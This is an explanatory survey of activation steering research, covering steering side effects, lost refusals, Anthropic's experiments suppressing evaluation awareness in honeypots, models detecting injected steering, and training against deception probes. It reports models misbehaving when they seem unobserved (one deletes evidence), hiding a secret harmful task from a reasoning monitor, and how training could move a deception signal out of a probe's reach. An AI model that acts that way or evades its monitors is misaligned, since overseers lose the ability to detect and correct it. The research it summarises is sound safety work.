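Suppose a layer contains only two numbers, politeness has the direction (1, 0), and agreement with the user has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding 5 units of politeness changes the activations by (5, 0), which also raises the strength of agreement by 5 × 0.6 = 3. The edit would not change agreement only if the two directions were at right angles. A layer that represents more concepts than it has numbers can't have all their directions at right angles to each other.

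This overlap explains only part of the side effects, so comparing directions cannot fully predict them. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others in three language models. Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of these effects. Much of the rest probably arises in later layers, which combine the changed activations in complicated ways. The paper still calls side effects "remarkably forecastable", because its method can rank an edit's likely side effects in advance and predict whether each behaviour will become stronger or weaker.

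Strong steering also lowers general ability. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compares how fully each steering method expresses a concept with the average damage on eleven other measures. One trained method, A-PSR, raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on a small Gemma model and 1.30 on a larger one. The average damage was 0.11 and 0.12, after rescaling each measure to its range. Methods that need no training, such as a difference of averages, generally did worse. Some weak edits slightly improved the other measures, but no steering method had a better overall trade-off than prompting.

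An average can hide a serious failure. If ten of the eleven measures stayed the same and one fell by its entire range, the average damage would be only 1/11, or about 0.09. Developers therefore need to check each measure separately, especially those related to safety.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) looks for strengths at which contrastive activation addition changes a behaviour without reducing ability. It estimates the damage cautiously, so if scores fell by 1 point on average but the true fall could plausibly be 3, it uses 3. The paper chooses a layer and a strength on one set of tests, then checks the same settings on new tests. The vectors worked much better than control vectors of the same length, so their direction matters. But the chosen settings sometimes reduced abilities that the first tests had not covered, and success on those tests did not always carry over to open-ended writing.

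Steering does part of its damage by changing *attention*, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a language model draws on. The model computes a list of numbers for the current word, called a query, and one for each earlier word, called a key. It draws most on the words whose keys best match the query. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) finds that steering the queries redirects attention, and that this accounts for the loss of ability it reports. For instance, a model steered towards politeness might draw less on a number it needs for a calculation.

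### Fewer refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous help, and steering can accidentally weaken this safeguard. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that three chat models refused fewer harmful requests when researchers steered them for harmless purposes, such as keeping the output format consistent. The refusal rate fell by 2 to 32 percentage points, even though the requests contained no attempt to trick the model.

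The size of the loss depended heavily on the model and on the purpose of the steering, so a safety test of the original model is weak evidence of how safe the steered version is. Developers can repeat the test after choosing a vector, as they would after further training, but they would have to test every vector and strength they intend to use, and any combinations they plan to use.

### Suppressing a model's sense of being tested

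A model might behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test. Anthropic has tried to measure this effect by finding directions that represent this recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, and steering against those directions.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the first of these experiments. The researchers used ten sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four vectors derived from pairs of prompts. One pair consisted of a statement that the AI was being tested in a simulated conversation and a statement that it was talking to a user. The researchers suppressed one vector at a time in 100 *honeypots*, invented situations that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved.

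Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in more than 80% of the honeypots and never misbehaved. Suppressing each of the vectors made it mention testing less often, and suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of cases. Steering with ten random features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so a disturbance of that strength isn't enough by itself to cause it. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots without any steering.

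In one honeypot, an AI assistant has shared its company's techniques with students, and a maintenance window gives it a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a record. The unsteered model refused to delete anything. With the "testing" vector suppressed, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. It wrote down no reasoning about the deletion, though Claude usually does reason in writing when it misbehaves in such scenarios without steering. Anthropic suggests that steering may have pushed the model into taking every available action without much thought, or made it reason less well.

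Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models, using different vectors, strengths and tests, so the results in the table are only roughly comparable. In an *automated audit*, another AI invents scenarios and questions the model over several turns.

| Model and test | Misbehaviour after suppression | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, honeypots | Rose from 0% to at most 8–9% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, sabotage of research | Rose from 0% to a few per cent | – |
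| Sonnet 4.5, financial crimes | Stayed at 0% | – |
| Opus 4.5, automated audits | Rose modestly | Similar but weaker effect |
| Opus 4.5, blackmail | Rose slightly with some vectors | No rise |
| Opus 4.6, automated audits | Rose moderately with one of four vectors | Much smaller effect |
| Opus 4.6, sabotage, framing and blackmail | Stayed near 0% | Stayed near 0% |

In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic concludes that some of the rise in the audits came from steering itself, not from the loss of evaluation awareness. Suppressing some of the vectors even improved the model's behaviour on tests of deception and flattery. In results included in the same card, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.5 mentioned testing about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 but was 2–3% more accurate at telling tests from real use when asked. The absence of such mentions is therefore poor evidence that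 a model hasn't recognised a test.

Anthropic checked whether steering had removed Claude Opus 4.6's awareness that it was being tested. It applied an *activation oracle*, a model that describes another model's activations in words, at 50 random points in each transcript of the blackmail test. Steering had nearly eliminated written remarks about testing. The oracle's descriptions indicated awareness in fewer transcripts than before, but still in a fairly large share. If Opus 4.6 behaved well in those transcripts, it may have done so because it still recognised the test.

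Opus 4.6's misbehaviour increased most in cooperation with human misuse and with harmful instructions from the company deploying it. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, suppression had a similar effect on that model and changed deception and power-seeking only a little. Even when steered, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

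These experiments are evidence that the suppressed representations affect behaviour in some tests, but they don't measure how often a model would misbehave in real use. A suppressed vector might mix evaluation awareness with a representation of ethical behaviour. Anthropic can't rule this out but considers it unlikely, because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad conduct. A rise in misbehaviour also doesn't show that a model has been strategically deceiving its testers, since noticing a test might just remind it of its principles.

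Suppression could also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic points out that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how Claude recognises misuse. If so, a model in real use would still make this check and could still refuse, while the steered model has lost the ability to make it.

Evaluation awareness persisted as of June 2026. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Claude Mythos 5 also reasons at significant rates about being graded, and Anthropic notes that it doesn't always write this reasoning down. The outside critique *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It adds that most of the AI evaluators belong to the same family as the model they assess,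 so they may agree because they share assumptions.

### Steering as an investigator's tool

Steering can also help auditors find behaviour that a model conceals. In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and train it not to confess. An AI investigator then tries to discover the behaviour with a set of tools. One tool steers the model with an *honesty vector*, the difference between the model's activations when it is prompted to be honest and when it is prompted to deceive.

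The original honesty vector seems to have made investigators slightly worse at finding hidden behaviours. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that, on two groups of models, investigators found 35–39% of these behaviours with that vector and 42–44% with no steering. With the paper's own honesty vector, they found 83–91%. The paper attributes the improvement to better examples for computing the vector and a different way of applying it. Two vectors with the same name can therefore have opposite effects on an audit, and auditors could tell which one to trust only because they knew what the researchers had planted.

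Auditors can check an unfamiliar model by computing the same concept from several sources and comparing the results. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) does this in tests for bias, including one on judicial decisions. Steering gave more consistent bias scores across sources than changing the wording of the input did. Consistent scores can still be wrong, because every source could mix the same two concepts.

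### Models that notice an edit

An audit could also go wrong if the model notices the steering. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether Claude can notice steering. The researchers told the model that they might insert a "thought", added a concept's direction to its activations in some trials but not others, and asked whether it noticed anything.

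In one trial, researchers took the difference between Claude Opus 4.1's activations on text in capital letters and on ordinary text, and injected it into the model. The model immediately reported an injected thought and identified it as something to do with capitals. It couldn't have worked this out by reading its own answer, because the injection had not yet affected the answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength.

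Steering might make a model say "yes" to any question, so false alarms matter as much as detections. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeats the experiment with 821 concepts in a Qwen and a Llama model, and finds substantial detection at some layers. Without an injection, Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 trials and Llama none in 50. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rates could still be as high as about 10% and 6%. The paper also tests the steered models with absurd questions, such as whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow. The models said yes to these less often than they detected real injections.

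The Qwen and Llama models often detected that a concept had been injected but named the wrong one. Both gave certain answers especially often, such as "apple" and "dog". This suggests that they detect a disturbance in their activations but cannot identify the concept behind it.

Models detect some concepts much more easily than others. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests 500 concepts 100 times each and reports an average detection rate of 38.2%. The model detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 of them never. It easily detected concrete, distinctive concepts such as garlic, scorpions and thunderstorms, but never detected others, including irony, karma and pillows. It gave no false alarms in the ordinary trials, which were numbered 1 to 10, but telling it that it was in "Trial 30" reliably made it report apples.

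*Latent Introspection* (2026) steers a Qwen model only while it reads the first part of a conversation, then asks about the injection after the steering has stopped. The model's word probabilities still contain evidence of the injection, even though the vector can no longer push the answer towards "yes". Instructions have a large but inconsistent effect on detection. A document about introspection improved Qwen's accuracy but cut that of a larger Llama model from 75% to 38%. The paper also cites a study in which removing the directions for refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Models may therefore detect steering more often than they normally report it.

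Training can make models far more reliable at detecting steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) fine-tuned seven models to notice injected vectors and tested them on concepts they had not seen in training. The best model detected 95.5% of the injections, named the concept 71.2% of the time, and gave no false alarms on unsteered inputs. The training did not help the models resist steering, which changed their answers to questions about facts and safety more than it changed the original models' answers.

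Fonseca Rivera concludes that safety tests should not assume models are unable to detect steering. When Anthropic suppresses evaluation awareness, for example, a model could in principle notice the steering and take it as a sign that it is in a test. Models that had been told to look for injections detected only 20% of them, so this is unlikely to explain much of Anthropic's results. Future models could detect steering more often, particularly if their training data describes such experiments.

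### Training against a probe

Developers might be tempted to use a probe for deception as a training signal as well as a test. They would then train the network to minimise

task error + λ × probe reading

where λ sets the penalty for activations that look deceptive. Suppose the network marks a deceptive answer by setting the first number in a layer to 1, and the probe reads that number. Training can reduce the penalty by making the network honest. It can also reduce it by moving the mark to the second number, where later layers can still use it but the probe can't detect it. If deception helps with the task, moving the mark gives a lower total than becoming honest.

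The mark may be hard to move if many parts of the network read it in a common format, as Anthropic found for some concepts in Claude's shared workspace. Developers could also train a new probe to find the mark in its new place. But if the new probe is also used in the training signal, training can move the mark again.

Anthropic's system cards contain some evidence about a similar problem with the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6, it tried to keep the content of this reasoning from affecting rewards, although an error let the content count in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. To check for hidden messages, the researchers trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase, which would have erased most information hidden in the choice of words. The two copies did about equally well on competition mathematics,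 so the reasoning probably contained little that people couldn't read.

This is mildly encouraging for developers who keep a signal out of training, but Anthropic did not train a comparison model against the signal. In a less reassuring test from the same card, researchers told models to carry out a secret harmful task while a monitor read their reasoning. Opus 4.5 mentioned the task in 74% of cases and Opus 4.6 in only 26%. Anthropic suggests this may be a side effect of training on text that includes earlier models' reasoning. A signal can therefore become less informative even if developers never deliberately train against it.

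The training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example where good behaviour in tests was the target. As it progressed, the model misbehaved less in honeypots, while features such as "Fake or suspicious content" became more active. Suppressing evaluation awareness raised misbehaviour more in an earlier version than in the final one. Anthropic infers that the model improved partly because it recognised the tests and partly for unrelated reasons.

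Using a probe to choose between finished models can also make it less reliable, but much less so than training against it. If developers train eight versions and release the one with the lowest reading, their choice adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of selection. Training against the probe adjusts the weights over a very large number of steps, which creates far more opportunities to lower the reading without removing what the probe is meant to detect.

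### Narrower edits and monitoring

One remedy is to steer only on inputs that need it. *AlphaSteer* (2025) aims to make a model refuse malicious prompts without affecting its answers to harmless ones. It learns a transformation that barely changes activations from harmless prompts. Suppose those activations always have the form (a, 0), while activations from malicious prompts have a positive second number. A rule that adds the second number times a refusal vector would leave (3, 0) unchanged, but would push (3, 2) towards refusal by adding twice that vector.

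In *AlphaSteer*'s own measurements, the activations of harmless prompts barely moved, while those of disguised malicious prompts moved towards refusal. The protection depends on the two groups having different activations, so a malicious prompt disguised well enough to produce the same activations as a harmless one would not be corrected.

Researchers can also remove the part of a steering vector that causes the damage. The method in *Don't Lose Focus* adjusts the vector so that it disturbs attention less. If an important word has the key (1, 0), adding (1, 2) to a query raises the query's match with that word by 1, but adding only (0, 2) leaves the match unchanged. A vector at right angles to every key would have no effect on attention, so such a method has to choose which matches to protect. *Don't Lose Focus* reports a better balance between steering and ability, but the method applies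 only to steering through queries.

Steering for a shorter time helps too. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steers the model OLMo 3 7B at the end of the prompt and for a short stretch of its answer. For each duration, the researchers chose the strength that gave the most control while the model kept at least 80% of its original score on a test of general ability. Steering for a short stretch kept most of the control of steering the whole answer and did less damage. In one case, steering only the last word fragment of a prompt made the model begin with "Sorry", and it then completed the refusal without further steering.

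Monitoring avoids these side effects because it doesn't change the activations. During the training of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic tracked features related to deception and evaluation awareness and saw no substantial increase in either. A feature labelled "holding back true thoughts" became active when the model left out information it had received in a hidden instruction. Another, labelled "fraud/deception", became active during role-play, so people still have to read the transcripts to find out why a feature became active.

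Features that change behaviour when researchers suppress them may be poor at predicting that behaviour. On 1,000 answers from an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the features for evaluation awareness predicted which answers would be misaligned only slightly better than chance. Anthropic says they explain a small but nonzero fraction of the variation.

### Safeguard or research tool

Guide Labs argues in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) that steering can serve as a safeguard. Developers can control Steerling-8B by suppressing the concepts that are active during a harmful answer, or by replacing the concepts for a harmful prompt with those of the reply "I cannot help with that". The company reports that this reduced harmful answers from 80% to 29% on a set of dangerous prompts, and claims a larger effect than fine-tuning a Llama model on 10,000 corrected examples.

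The comparison involves two different models, and Guide Labs gives no figure for how often steering also blocks harmless requests. If developers replace the concepts only for harmful prompts, they first need a way to identify those prompts, and a system that could do so reliably could refuse them without steering. The remaining 29% is also high for a safeguard. Someone who tried five unrelated prompts, each with a 29% chance of success, would have about an 82% chance (1 − 0.71⁵) of getting at least one harmful answer. The company acknowledges that it has only begun to test the method's reliability.

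Basu and colleagues found that editing Steerling-8B's hazard concepts worked no better than random edits. They also edited Qwen at the layer where recognised and missed hazards differed most, which fixed 6 of 79 missed hazards but broke 6 of 65 correct answers. These failures are compatible with Guide Labs' results, because producing a stock refusal is much easier than making a correct medical judgement. A safeguard that must distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones needs that kind of judgement.

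Anthropic's use of steering fits Jørgensen and Hansen's view that the method suits research better than products. The company's system cards report using steering to investigate models before release, and it recommends making the examination of a model's internals a standard part of safety testing. Researchers can tolerate an edit that often fails if they compare it with random vectors and repeat the experiment, but a safeguard has to work on the particular request it receives.

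The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to notice when something is wrong. Basu and colleagues argue that such rules assume people can then correct the error. If the researchers' hazard probe remains accurate on new patients, a hospital could use it to send suspicious cases to a doctor instead of steering the model towards a different answer.
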